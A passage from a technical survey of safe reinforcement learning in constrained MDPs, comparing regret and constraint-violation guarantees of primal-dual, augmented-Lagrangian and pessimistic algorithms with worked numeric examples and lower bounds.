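| OptDual-CMDP | H²√(S𝒩K) + ρH√K | (1 + 1/ρ) H²√(S𝒩K) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√(S𝒩K) + (1 + ρ)H²√K | (1 + 1/ρ) H²√(S𝒩K) + H²√K |

H²√(S𝒩K) is the estimation error of OptCMDP, printed again without the factor A under the root. A small safety gap makes ρ large, so mistaking ρ for the safety gap reverses the meaning of the theorems. A large ρ worsens the regret bound but lowers the factor 1 + 1/ρ in the violation bound. That factor is large when the safe policy earns nearly as much as π*, probably because the optimal multiplier is then close to zero and small errors in the estimated reward outweigh it. In the example, the factor is 5.

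A short argument shows where the √K comes from and why it applies only to the signed sum. Suppose the agent knows the process. Truncating at zero can only raise the price, so λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ + η(C(πₖ) − τ). Adding this up over all episodes gives

Signed(K) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η.

The multiplier λₖ is also bounded. If πₖ is a best response to λₖ and exceeds the limit, its Lagrangian is at most H and at least that of π̄, which is at least λₖγ. The multiplier therefore rises only while λₖ ≤ H/γ, and each rise is at most ηH. The signed violation is then at most H/(ηγ) + H, which is of order √K when η is of order 1/√K. If the agent has to estimate the process, the estimation error adds to this bound. The argument does not bound the overshoot in a single episode. A cautious episode lowers the multiplier, which makes a later overshoot more likely.

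Efroni and colleagues don't think the weaker count is an artefact of their analysis, because the known convergence results for this kind of gradient method have the same limitation. They left open whether any Lagrangian method could do better.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP also caps λ at ρ to keep Qₖ bounded. This cap is too tight in the example. If the agent knows the process and λ has reached 1/4, all policies tie, λ can't rise further, and nothing makes the agent return to the limit. Theorem 6 therefore probably needs a cap somewhat above ρ, and Efroni and colleagues remark that a larger cap also works.

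*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) sets the cap at 2H/γ. Its algorithm, OPDOP, updates the policy with the same kind of exponential step, after mixing in a small share of uniformly random actions. It handles very large or infinite state spaces, assuming the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The regret and violation bounds are both of order dH³√K and don't depend on S. The violation bound, too, covers only the signed count.

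### Ten thousand episodes of alternation

The two-course example shows how little this count can mean. Suppose the agent knows both courses exactly, starts with λ = 0, plays the best response to λ in every episode, and uses a step size of 0.1. The risky course is the best response as long as 1 − 4λ is positive. Each risky episode is 2 over the limit and raises λ by 0.2, and each safe episode lowers it by 0.2.

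| Episode | λ | 1 − 4λ | Course | Expected cost | Signed violation so far | Positive-part violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | risky | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | risky | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | safe | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | risky | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | safe | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The dual variable then alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 forever. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has taken the risky course 5,001 times. The signed regret is −1, and the signed violation is 4 and has never exceeded 4, but the positive-part violation is 10,002.

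A smaller step size doesn't help. For this problem, the step size from Theorem 5 is η = 0.25/(4 × 100) = 0.000625. The agent takes the risky course about 200 times in a row before the dual variable reaches 0.25, then alternates. The signed violation is about 400, which is H√K, and the positive-part violation is about 10,200. The dual variable now moves in tiny steps, but the best response still switches completely from one course to the other. Backward induction always returns a deterministic policy, and the optimal policy here is a coin toss, so OptDual-CMDP can never play it.

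Gradual policy updates replace the jumps with a slow swing. Let x be the probability of the risky course, starting at x = 1/2 and λ = 0, and suppose the cap on the price is high enough not to matter. While the price is below 1/4, x grows. The expected cost is then over the limit, so the price rises, passes 1/4 and starts to push x down, but it goes on rising until x is back at 1/2. By then it is too high, and x falls well below 1/2 before the price comes down. If both step sizes are equal and very small, the quantity

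4 ln(1 + eˡ) − 2l + 2λ² − λ, with l = ln(x/(1 − x)),

stays constant along the way, so the pair (x, λ) runs round a closed loop and never gets closer to the solution. On this loop the price swings between 0 and 1/2, and x between about 0.38 and 0.62. The expected cost swings between 1.5 and 2.5, and it is over the limit half of the time.

This happens in simulations too. When Müller and colleagues ran both of Efroni and colleagues' Lagrangian algorithms on random CMDPs with five states, five actions and five steps, the policies kept oscillating around the limit. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but didn't change their size. Müller and colleagues had to make reward and safety conflict to produce the oscillations, because a randomly drawn limit is usually easy to meet.

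### What the average policy satisfies

The signed count does guarantee something about the mixture policy, the random draw from π₁, …, π_K mentioned in the last section. Its expected cost is the average of the K expected costs:

C(mixture) = τ + (1/K) Σₖ (C(πₖ) − τ).

The last term is the signed violation divided by K, so a √K bound on the signed violation means the mixture exceeds the limit by at most order 1/√K. In the example, the mixture has an expected cost of 2.0004 and an expected reward of 0.5001. The same identity holds for reward, which is why this kind of analysis naturally produces signed bounds.

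The agent can also turn the mixture into an ordinary memoryless policy, but it has to average occupancy measures rather than action probabilities. Suppose one policy always reaches a state and takes action a there, and another reaches it in a tenth of its episodes and takes action b. The memoryless equivalent of their fifty-fifty mixture takes a in that state with probability 1/1.1, about 0.91. Averaging the action probabilities would give 0.5, and the resulting policy would in general have a different expected cost from the mixture.

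A signed bound may be enough for someone who learns in a simulator and deploys only the mixture, but an agent that learns on a real system plays the 5,001 risky episodes there while learning.

### A penalty that grows within the episode

The first repair appeared in 2023. Müller and colleagues replaced the linear price with a quadratic penalty, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian method. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, chooses the policy that maximises

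R̃(π) − [λ + η(C̃(π) − τ)]₊² / (2η),

where the tildes mark optimistic estimates, and then updates λ as OptDual-CMDP does. The penalty for one more unit of cost is now λ + η(C̃(π) − τ), which is exactly the price after the update. An overshoot therefore becomes more expensive while the agent is still choosing the policy, instead of one episode later.

In the example, with the same step size of 0.1 and the same start at λ = 0, the alternation disappears:

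| Episode | λ | Probability of the risky course | Expected cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and later | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The positive-part violation stops growing at 2.5. For an unknown process, the paper proves a bound of order √K on both positive-part regret and positive-part violation.

The method has two costs. The square of an expected cost is not an expected cost, so the best policy is no longer the solution of an ordinary MDP. Müller and colleagues solve the problem with a Frank–Wolfe scheme, which repeatedly replaces the penalty with a linear approximation and solves the resulting MDP. The other cost is a long preparation phase. The proof needs the optimistic model to contain a policy that is safe by a margin, and to ensure this the agent first plays one strictly safe policy over and over. It must know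 this policy beforehand, along with a lower bound on its safety gap. The number of such episodes is of order

max{ S²AH³/((1 − ν)γ), 𝒩SAH⁴/((1 − ν)²γ²) },

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the share of the safety gap that must survive in the model. For S = 5, A = 3, H = 10, 𝒩 = 5, γ = 1 and ν = 1/2, this is 3 million episodes before constants and logarithms. These episodes violate nothing, but the agent gives up reward in all of them.

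### Friction

In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues kept the simple exponential update and damped the oscillation instead. They add μ(𝓗(π) + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where 𝓗(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and μ is a small weight. The entropy term breaks the tie between policies, so that every price has a single best response. The λ² term changes the price update to

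λₖ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)λₖ + η(C̃ₖ(πₖ) − τ),

with truncation at zero and at a cap. The factor 1 − ημ works like friction, and the distance to the equilibrium of the modified game shrinks by about this factor in each episode, apart from errors caused by the step size and the estimates.

The modified game has a slightly different solution, though. At its equilibrium, the update leaves λ unchanged, so the expected cost exceeds the limit by μλ. In the example with μ = 0.1, λ settles near 0.249 and the policy exceeds the limit by about 0.025 in every episode. To remove this excess, μ has to go to zero as K grows, which also weakens the damping. The best compromise in the paper sets μ = K^(−1/7) and a step size proportional to K^(−5/7), and lets the cap on λ grow like K^(1/14). The positive-part regret and violation are then both at most of order K^0.93.

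The exponent is 13/14, rounded up, which makes the bound very weak in practice. The bound on average violation per episode falls like K^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. The paper also describes a way to make most episodes strictly safe in expectation by tightening the limit by order K^(−1/28). The share of episodes over the original limit is then of the same order, so it falls below 10% after about 10²⁸ episodes, ignoring constants.

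The algorithm did much better than this in the simulations on random CMDPs. The oscillations died down, and the regularised version had clearly lower positive-part regret and violation than the original, though the original was better on the signed counts. But Müller and colleagues tuned the parameters for these runs by hand. They report that with the values from the theorem, the benefit shows only after many episodes.

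### A price with two values

A few months later, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* obtained the √K rate with a simple primal-dual algorithm, CPD-PO. After each episode, CPD-PO sets that episode's Lagrange multiplier to 0 if the optimistic cost estimate of the policy it has just played is within the limit, and to (H + 1)/γ otherwise. The multiplier therefore switches between two values instead of changing gradually.

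The high multiplier, (H + 1)/γ, is large enough that any policy exceeding the limit scores worse than π*. By strong duality, a policy that exceeds the limit by y in expectation earns at most λ*y more than π*, and λ* is at most H/γ. Subtracting the penalty of (H + 1)y/γ leaves the policy's score at least y/γ below that of π*. In the example, the high multiplier is 2.5. A policy that takes the risky course with probability x scores x when x ≤ 1/2, and x − 2.5(4x − 2) = 5 − 9x above that. This score has a sharp peak at 1/2, whereas the Lagrangian at λ* was flat.

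The violation bound follows by addition. Every unit of positive-part violation makes the total score at least 1/γ worse than that of π*. The shortfall in total score is at most of order √K/γ, because CPD-PO updates its policy with an existing method for MDPs whose rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. (It has to allow for this, since the price jumps.) Multiplying by γ gives a violation bound that doesn't depend on the safety gap. For one limit it is

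Õ( H³|X|√(AK) + H⁵ ),

and the regret bound is the same expression divided by γ. Here |X| counts a state separately for every step at which it can occur, so in the notation used so far it can be as large as SH.

With |X| = SH, the leading term is H⁴S√(AK), which is H² times the bound for OptCMDP. Guaranteeing an average violation of at most 0.1 in the last section's five-state problem then takes 750 billion episodes, compared with 75 million for OptCMDP, but the algorithm never has to solve a linear program. It must also be given γ. If that value is too large, the penalty would be too low to deter every violation.

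### Decaying safety margins

All the bounds so far let the total violation grow with K. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds it by a constant, up to logarithms. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, uses the same entropy and λ² terms as Müller and colleagues' 2024 method, but with weights that shrink over time. In episode t, it also replaces the limit τ with τ minus a safety margin of order t^(−1/6).

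The proof bounds the overshoot of each episode separately. It is at most

[ optimisation error + estimation error + regularisation bias − margin ]₊.

Each of the three errors shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/6), up to logarithms, so a margin that shrinks at this rate with large enough constants eventually exceeds their sum. From then on the positive part is zero. Some earlier primal-dual methods also used margins, including Liu and colleagues' OptPess-PrimalDual (next section), but their total margin only had to offset the total error, which isn't enough when only the positive parts are counted.

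The margin reduces the agent's reward by order t^(−1/6) in episode t, which adds up to order K^(5/6) over K episodes. Zuo and colleagues argue that this is the best balance their framework can reach, and that changing the decay rates alone would not reduce the regret to √K.

The constant in the violation bound is very large. At first the margin is so wide that perhaps no policy can satisfy the tightened limit, so the proof counts H units of violation per episode. This phase lasts on the order of (H³C_B)³ episodes, where C_B depends on S, A, H and the number of limits. For H = 10, that would be a billion episodes even if C_B were 1. This is a worst-case count, and a very wide margin should make the agent cautious. The experiments don't show how much violation occurs with the margin used in the proof, because Zuo and colleagues multiplied it by 10⁻⁵ to make the algorithm less conservative.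 With the smaller margin, FlexDOME had nearly zero violation throughout on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. Its reward regret was slightly higher than that of the strongest competitor in the standard setting with a fixed limit. When Zuo and colleagues removed the regularisation, the oscillations came back.

### Convergence of the last policy

As with OptCMDP, a bound on the positive-part sum still allows a bad last episode. Last-iterate convergence rules this out when K is large enough, because it means that R(π*) − R(πₖ) and [C(πₖ) − τ]₊ both go to zero as k grows. The agent can then stop late in training and keep its current policy instead of storing all K policies and drawing one at random.

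For a known process, Müller and colleagues prove that the regularised method gets within ε on both counts after a number of updates of order ε^(−10). They add that their proof of the K^0.93 bound also shows last-iterate convergence for an unknown process. Zuo and colleagues need only about ε^(−4) log(1/ε) updates, and at that point the expected cost is within the limit exactly. So far, fast rates and last-iterate convergence have not come together:

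| Algorithm | Positive-part violation | Positive-part regret | Guarantee for the last policy | Knowledge the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √K | √K | no | a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its safety gap |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) | yes | the safety gap, for the step size and the cap |
| CPD-PO (2024) | √K | √K | no | the safety gap |
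| FlexDOME (2026) | constant, up to logarithms | K^(5/6) | yes | the safety gap, for the cap |

Müller and colleagues describe their 2024 algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP. It doesn't need to be given a safe policy, but the step size and the cap in their theorem both depend on the safety gap.

In the two-course example, an agent using a method with last-iterate convergence eventually tosses a coin before every episode, like the agent in the first section, and still takes the risky course about half the time.

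## What zero constraint violation means and what it costs

The algorithms in the last two sections may all play some policies whose expected cost is above the limit. Zero violation means never playing such a policy, even in the first episode, when the agent hasn't learned anything yet. No agent can guarantee this without some prior knowledge. Suppose one of two actions costs 1 and the other costs 0, the limit is 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. If it takes the first action with probability x, its expected cost is x in one case and 1 − x in the other, and these can't both be at most 0.4. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a 2022 proof that sublinear regret and zero violation are incompatible without further assumptions, even in problems with a single state and a single step.

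Analyses usually assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy π̄. Stradi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For a self-driving car, this could be a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. The policy's safety gap, γ = τ − C(π̄), largely determines how much regret the zero-violation requirement adds.

### OptPess-LP

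OptPess-LP, the first algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is close to OptCMDP-bonus but reverses the sign of the cost correction. (An earlier algorithm with zero violation, C-UCRL, needed to know the transition probabilities.) Before each episode, the agent computes the same averages c̄, r̄ and p̄, but uses one half-width for all three:

β = √(Z/n), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).

It then raises each cost to c̄ + (1 + HS)β. As in OptCMDP-bonus, β covers the error in the cost and HSβ covers the errors in the transitions. If all the intervals contain the true values, then for every policy the expected cost computed from these raised costs and the estimated transitions is at least the true expected cost. Any policy whose computed cost is within the limit therefore also has a true expected cost within the limit.

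At first the raised costs are so high that perhaps no policy, not even π̄, has a pessimistic cost within the limit. So the agent plays π̄ in every episode until π̄'s pessimistic cost falls below (τ + C(π̄))/2, the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, the pessimistic cost of π̄ is at least γ/2 below the limit. In each later episode, the agent solves a linear program with on the order of SAH unknowns and plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most τ. Computing the midpoint requires C(π̄), but Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that the algorithm can work without knowing it.

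The one-step problem from the OptCMDP section, where the best policy acts half the time, shows the effect of changing the sign. With the same half-widths w as before, the agent now acts with probability 0.4/(0.8 + w):

| Times the agent has acted | Assumed cost of acting | Probability of acting | True expected cost | Reward below the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 220 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
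| about 880 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| about 3,540 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| about 14,150 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The expected cost now approaches the limit from below, and the agent pays for its uncertainty in reward instead of in violations.

### How the safety gap enters the regret

Pessimism creates a problem for the regret proof. OptCMDP has low regret because the optimal policy π* is available in every episode. Under pessimistic costs, π* usually appears to violate the constraint, so the agent can't play it.

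Liu and colleagues solve this with a mixture. Let u be the amount by which the pessimistic estimate overstates the cost of π*. The pessimistic cost of π* is then at most τ + u, and that of π̄ is at most τ − γ/2. A policy that plays π* with probability g and π̄ otherwise meets the limit on paper if

g = (γ/2)/(u + γ/2).

This mixture earns less than π* by at most (1 − g)H, which equals 2guH/γ. To make up for the loss, the algorithm adds a very large bonus to the rewards. Each reward becomes r̄ + αβ, with

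α = 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/γ.

The 1 + HS part of the bonus covers errors in the rewards and transitions. The last part covers the term 2guH/γ, since u is at most 2(1 + HS) times the sum of the half-widths along the path of π*. With this bonus, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least R(π*), and the agent chooses a policy whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the mixture's. The regret is then at most the total overestimate of reward, which contains the factor 1/γ.

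For S = 5, H = 10 and γ = 1, the agent raises each cost by 51β and each reward by 2,091β.

Theorem 3.1 reads as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation, and its regret is at most

Õ( (H³/γ)√(S³AK) + H⁵S³A/min(γ, γ²) ).

The first term is H/γ times the OptCMDP bound in the form that Liu and colleagues use. The second pays for the episodes with π̄, of which there are at most about H⁴S³A/min(γ, γ²). For the five-state problem with A = 3 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem gives:

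| Safety gap γ | Factor H/γ | Episodes until the first term averages 1 | Limit on episodes with π̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 94 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 | 10 | 375 million | 3.75 million |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 billion | 15 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | 37.5 billion | 375 million |

Constants make the start much slower. Suppose K is one billion, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, π̄ visits the same ten state-action pairs in every episode, and all the averages are exactly right. The pessimistic cost of π̄ then exceeds its true cost by 10 × 51 × √(33.1/n). This excess drops below γ/2 after about 34 million episodes, and until then the agent plays only π̄.

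### What δ measures

The probability 1 − δ in the theorem refers to the data the agent collects while learning. With unlucky data, some interval misses its true value, and the agent may treat an unsafe policy as safe. Liu and colleagues define a "good event" in which all the intervals hold in all K episodes, along with a condition on the visit counts that the regret bound needs. They prove that this event fails with probability at most δ. If it holds, every policy the agent plays has an expected cost within the limit. If it fails, the theorem guarantees nothing about any episode. If a hundred agents learn separately with δ = 0.05, then on average up to five of them may play a policy whose expected cost is over the limit, and the theorem doesn't limit how often or by how much.

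Reducing δ widens the confidence intervals only slightly because δ appears only inside a logarithm. In the example with one billion episodes, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 widens them by about 10%. The bound on the probability that the agent is wrong about the process becomes a thousand times smaller, but a given policy's episodes vary as much as before.

All three routes from the first section have an expected cost equal to the limit of 2, so they pass this test, even though one of them costs 3 in two thirds of the episodes.

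OptPess-LP would shift to that route gradually. Suppose route two earns the most reward, and there is also a fourth route that the agent knows always costs 1. Let the agent's pessimistic estimate of route two's cost be 2 + u, where u is the margin for uncertainty. The agent then takes route two with probability 1/(1 + u) and the fourth route otherwise. At u = 1, it takes route two half the time, and a third of the episodes end above the limit. At u = 0.1, the share is 61%, and it approaches 67% as u goes to zero. All of these policies satisfy the zero-violation condition. The margin happens to keep some episodes under the limit, but this protection fades as the agent learns.

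### Trying untested policies with a coin toss

S-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, explores from the first episode instead of waiting for the estimate of π̄ to improve. Stradi and colleagues designed it for problems in which the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs come from a fixed distribution. The agent computes an optimistic policy, as OptCMDP would, and then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to play that policy or π̄. It sets the bias from a pessimistic estimate Ĉ of the optimistic policy's cost. If Ĉ is above τ, the probability of playing π̄ is

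(Ĉ − τ)/(Ĉ − C(π̄)).

This makes the average of the two costs equal to τ if Ĉ is exact, and less than τ if it is too high.

In the first episode the agent has no data, so it assumes the worst possible cost, Ĉ = H. With H = 10, τ = 2 and C(π̄) = 1, it plays π̄ with probability 8/9 and an untested policy with probability 1/9. Even if the untested policy always costs 10, the expected cost is 10/9 + 8/9 = 2, which is within the limit. So an agent with zero violation may still incur the highest possible cost in its first episode.

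The guarantee holds because the coin toss counts as part of the policy, as in the coin example of the first section.

The same coin appears in Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, who extend zero violation to problems with several rewards, such as speed and energy use. No single policy is usually best for all of them, so the user states a preference as a weight wᵢ for each reward. Their algorithm, CSTRL, then minimises

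μ ln Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π))/μ ),

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward i, Vᵢ* is the most that any safe policy can earn of it, and μ and ι are small constants. For small μ, this is close to the largest weighted shortfall from the best safe value. The values Vᵢ* are unknown, so the agent also runs one auxiliary policy for each reward in every round, and these have to be safe too.

The best compromise among safe policies can be worse on every reward than some unsafe policy, so it wouldn't work to ignore safety at first and then discard the unsafe policies.

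Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent executes and the policy it returns at the end have expected costs within the limit. They describe this as the first such guarantee for several rewards that comes with efficient learning. The algorithm tosses the coin at the start of an episode and follows the result until the episode ends, and the proof averages the cost over the toss, as for S-OPS.

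The safety gap γ matters even more here, because the bound grows as 1/γ². After T rounds, the shortfall of the returned policy is at most of order (H/γ)²H³√(S³A/T). One factor of 1/γ probably arises because the agent must play π̄ more often when the gap is small, and the other because it then collects less data about its own policies. For the five-state problem with γ = 1, the shortfall bound falls to 1 after about 3.75 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 375 million episodes for the OptPess-LP bound on average regret.

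Li and colleagues also cover the case where the agent knows π̄ but not its cost. The agent plays π̄ until the average cost is clearly below the limit, which takes at most 1 + 8H² ln(4T/δ)/γ² episodes when there is a single limit. With H = 10, γ = 1, T equal to one billion and δ = 0.05, that is about 20,000 episodes, far fewer than it takes to learn the rest of the process.

### Without a known safe policy

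If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one, the early episodes may exceed the limit. The total violation can still stay below a constant that doesn't depend on K.

OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, needs only the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, and not the policy itself. It uses optimistic costs, like OptDual-CMDP, but tightens the limit in episode k by a margin

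εₖ = 5H²√(S³A) (ln(k/δ′) + 1)/√(k ln(k/δ′)), with δ′ = δ/(16S²AH).

After each episode, the multiplier changes by the estimated expected cost plus εₖ minus τ, with truncation at zero. Adding up these changes over all episodes bounds the signed violation by

(total estimation error) + λ_{K+1} − Σₖ εₖ.

The estimation error is at most about 8H²√(S³AK ln(K/δ′)), and the multiplier is of order H²√K. The margins add up to about 10H²√(S³AK ln(K/δ′)), so for large K they exceed the sum of these two terms, and only the violation from the early episodes remains.

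That constant is very large. The tightened problem is certain to have a solution once εₖ is at most γ, but the proof allows for H − τ units of violation in every episode until εₖ is at most γ/2. Liu and colleagues put the number of these episodes at order H⁴S³A/γ², which is 3.75 million for S = 5, A = 3, H = 10 and γ = 1. In a footnote they multiply by the simpler factor H, which gives 37.5 million units of violation. Multiplying by H − τ = 8 instead gives 30 million. With the same values, a √K bound of the form H²√(S³AK) reaches 37.5 million only after 375 million episodes, so the constant bound is no improvement before then.

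These figures leave out logarithms and the factor of 5 in the margin. With the full formula for εₖ and δ = 0.05, the margin falls to γ/2 only after about 14 billion episodes. At 8 units per episode, the total violation by then could reach roughly 113 billion units.

The bound also covers only the signed sum. That sum stayed bounded for the alternating agent in the last section too, even though the agent took the risky course 5,001 times.

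CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, bounds the positive-part violation by a constant. It first plays only to reduce cost, ignoring reward. Once the observed costs are too far below the limit to be explained by chance, it takes the mixture of all policies played so far as its π̄ and switches to S-OPS. Only the first phase can violate the limit. Li and colleagues use the same approach and obtain a first phase of order (H⁴S²A + H²)/γ² episodes for one limit. In the five-state problem this is about 750,000 episodes, or at most 7.5 million units of violation, again before constants and logarithms. This is lower than the constant for OptPess-PrimalDual, even though it bounds the stronger, positive-part count. FlexDOME, from the last section, keeps the positive-part total nearly constant by using a decaying safety margin instead.

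### DOPE, Triple-Q and large state spaces

Later work reduced the regret and computation that zero violation requires. Like OptPess-LP, DOPE (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2022) uses a reward bonus and pessimistic costs, but it also chooses transitions optimistically within their intervals. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives DOPE's regret as Õ((H³/γ)√(S²AK)), which is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S. In the five-state problem with γ = 1, this reduces the episodes needed for an average regret of 1 from 375 million to 75 million.

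Triple-Q (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) saves memory and computation by keeping running estimates of each action's future reward and future cost instead of estimating transition probabilities. It also keeps a "virtual queue", which serves as the multiplier and grows when the estimated cost exceeds a tightened limit. But its regret is of order K^(4/5), and its zero-violation result holds only once K is large enough. That result covers the total violation over all episodes, so individual policies may exceed the limit.

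DOPE and OptPess-LP solve linear programs whose size grows with the number of states, so they don't scale to very large state spaces. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves the first zero-violation result with √K regret for linear CMDPs, where d known features describe the transitions, as in OPDOP's setting. The previous best algorithm for linear CMDPs exceeded the limit while learning and needed on the order of K^H computations, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. The new algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, has regret of order (1/γ)√(d⁵H⁸K) plus a constant of order 1/γ², and its computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

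It avoids the linear program by choosing actions at random, with higher probability for actions of higher estimated value. The estimated value combines an optimistic estimate of the reward with a pessimistic estimate of the constraint, which is weighted by a single number λ. The agent finds λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Kitamura and colleagues also change the rule for playing π̄. In the one-step case they use to explain it, the agent plays π̄ only in rounds when its uncertainty about π̄'s own cost exceeds γ/2. Each such round adds data about π̄, so the number of these rounds grows only like ln(K)/γ².

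The "episode-wise safety" in the paper's title means that the policy's expected total cost is within the limit in every episode. The paper's example of why a limit on each step would be too strict is a drone that may draw a lot of power for a moment but must not drain its battery. The guarantee limits the drone's expected consumption, so it can still drain its battery on some flights.

### The gap factor is probably unavoidable

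All of these regret bounds get worse as the safety gap γ shrinks, and two small problems suggest why they have to. In both, the limit τ on average cost is 0.5, and the agent chooses between a safe action, which earns nothing and costs τ − γ on average, and a risky one, which earns 1. The risky action costs 1 with probability 0.505 in the first problem and 0.5 in the second, and otherwise costs nothing. After 10,000 tries of the risky action, the standard error of its average cost is 0.005, so the agent can't reliably tell the two problems apart.

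To respect the limit in the first problem, the agent has to take the safe action in at least a share 0.005/(γ + 0.005) of the episodes. If it does the same in the second problem, where the best policy always takes the risky action, it loses this share of the reward. Over 10,000 episodes, the regret is about 100 if γ = 0.5, 476 if γ = 0.1 and 2,000 if γ = 0.02. An agent that may exceed the limit by √K = 100 in total can avoid this regret by taking the risky action every time, because its total violation in the first problem is only 0.005 × 10,000 = 50.

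Theorem 7 of Stradi and colleagues is the general version. It uses two CMDPs, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm keeps its violation below order √K in the first, its regret in the second is at least of order √K/γ, with probability close to 3/4. This holds whether the violation is zero, constant or slowly growing. The theorem doesn't rule out a milder dependence on the other quantities. The bounds for S-OPS and CSTRL, which contain 1/γ² when the gap is small, are still above this lower bound.

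Kitamura and colleagues write that it is open whether the factor 1/γ in front of √K can be removed, which conflicts with Theorem 7. They compare their result with an older lower bound for one-step problems, of order max(√(AK), 1/γ²), which doesn't settle the question. The pair of small problems supports Theorem 7, so the factor is probably necessary in the worst case.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

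Someone who can learn offline and needs only one good policy at the end can ask the simpler question of how much data it takes to find one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes two versions of this problem. Relaxed feasibility is the PAC requirement from the OptCMDP section, which lets both the expected reward and the expected cost miss their targets by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same shortfall in reward, but the expected cost must not exceed the limit.

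Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action. For discounted problems, they show that the relaxed version needs no more data than an ordinary MDP, up to logarithmic factors. The strict version needs more data by a factor of order (H/γ)², where H is the effective length of the discounted problem and γ is now the largest safety gap of any policy. They also prove a matching lower bound for the strict version, so no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case.

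Liu, Li and Yang obtain the same picture for an agent that has to learn by playing episodes:

| Requirement on the final policy | Episodes | S = 5, A = 3, H = 10, ε = 0.1, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: cost at most τ + ε | SAH³/ε² | 1.5 million |
| Strict: cost at most τ | SAH⁵/(ε²γ²) | 150 million |

Both columns leave out constants and logarithms. The factor of 100 comes from how precisely the algorithm must estimate the expected cost. In the relaxed version, it loosens the limit by ε/2 = 0.05, so it can tolerate estimation errors of that size. In the strict version, it has to tighten the limit to allow for errors. Tightening by Δ can reduce the reward by up to ΔH/γ, and the algorithm keeps this loss to at most ε/2 by choosing Δ = γε/(2H) = 0.005. It must therefore estimate the expected cost ten times more precisely, which takes a hundred times as much data.

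The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies to learning from episodes. A simulator can generate whole episodes step by step, so an algorithm that learned faster from episodes would also beat the simulator lower bound. The bound for the relaxed case matches a known lower bound for ordinary MDPs.

The algorithm re-estimates the transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and it uses only the data collected since the last update. This keeps the estimates nearly independent of the policies derived from them. Earlier proofs could achieve this only with looser bounds. The agent must know the gap in advance to set the tightened limit.

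Liu, Li and Yang call the strict result "zero violation", but it applies to the policy the algorithm returns, not to the ones it plays while learning. The returned policy is a mixture of all K policies played during learning, and the proof shows that their average expected cost is within the limit. During learning, the bound covers only the signed sum of violations, so some of the K policies may have an expected cost above the limit, and a user who runs the mixture will sometimes draw one of them.

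## From expected cost to the cost of a single episode

Every bound so far concerns the expected costs C(πₖ), but the realised cost of episode k, Xₖ, can be far from C(πₖ). Over many episodes these differences largely average out, so a violation bound also limits the total realised cost. It does much less to limit the number of episodes whose realised cost exceeds τ.

### The total over a run

The agent fixes πₖ before episode k starts. Given everything that happened earlier, the average of Xₖ is therefore C(πₖ), and the difference Xₖ − C(πₖ) is luck with an average of zero. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far it can drift. Since every Xₖ lies between 0 and H,

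P( Σₖ (Xₖ − C(πₖ)) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2t²/(KH²)).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives t = H√(K ln(1/δ)/2). By the definition of signed violation, the expected costs add up to Kτ + Signed(K). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₖ Xₖ ≤ Kτ + Signed(K) + H√(K ln(1/δ)/2).

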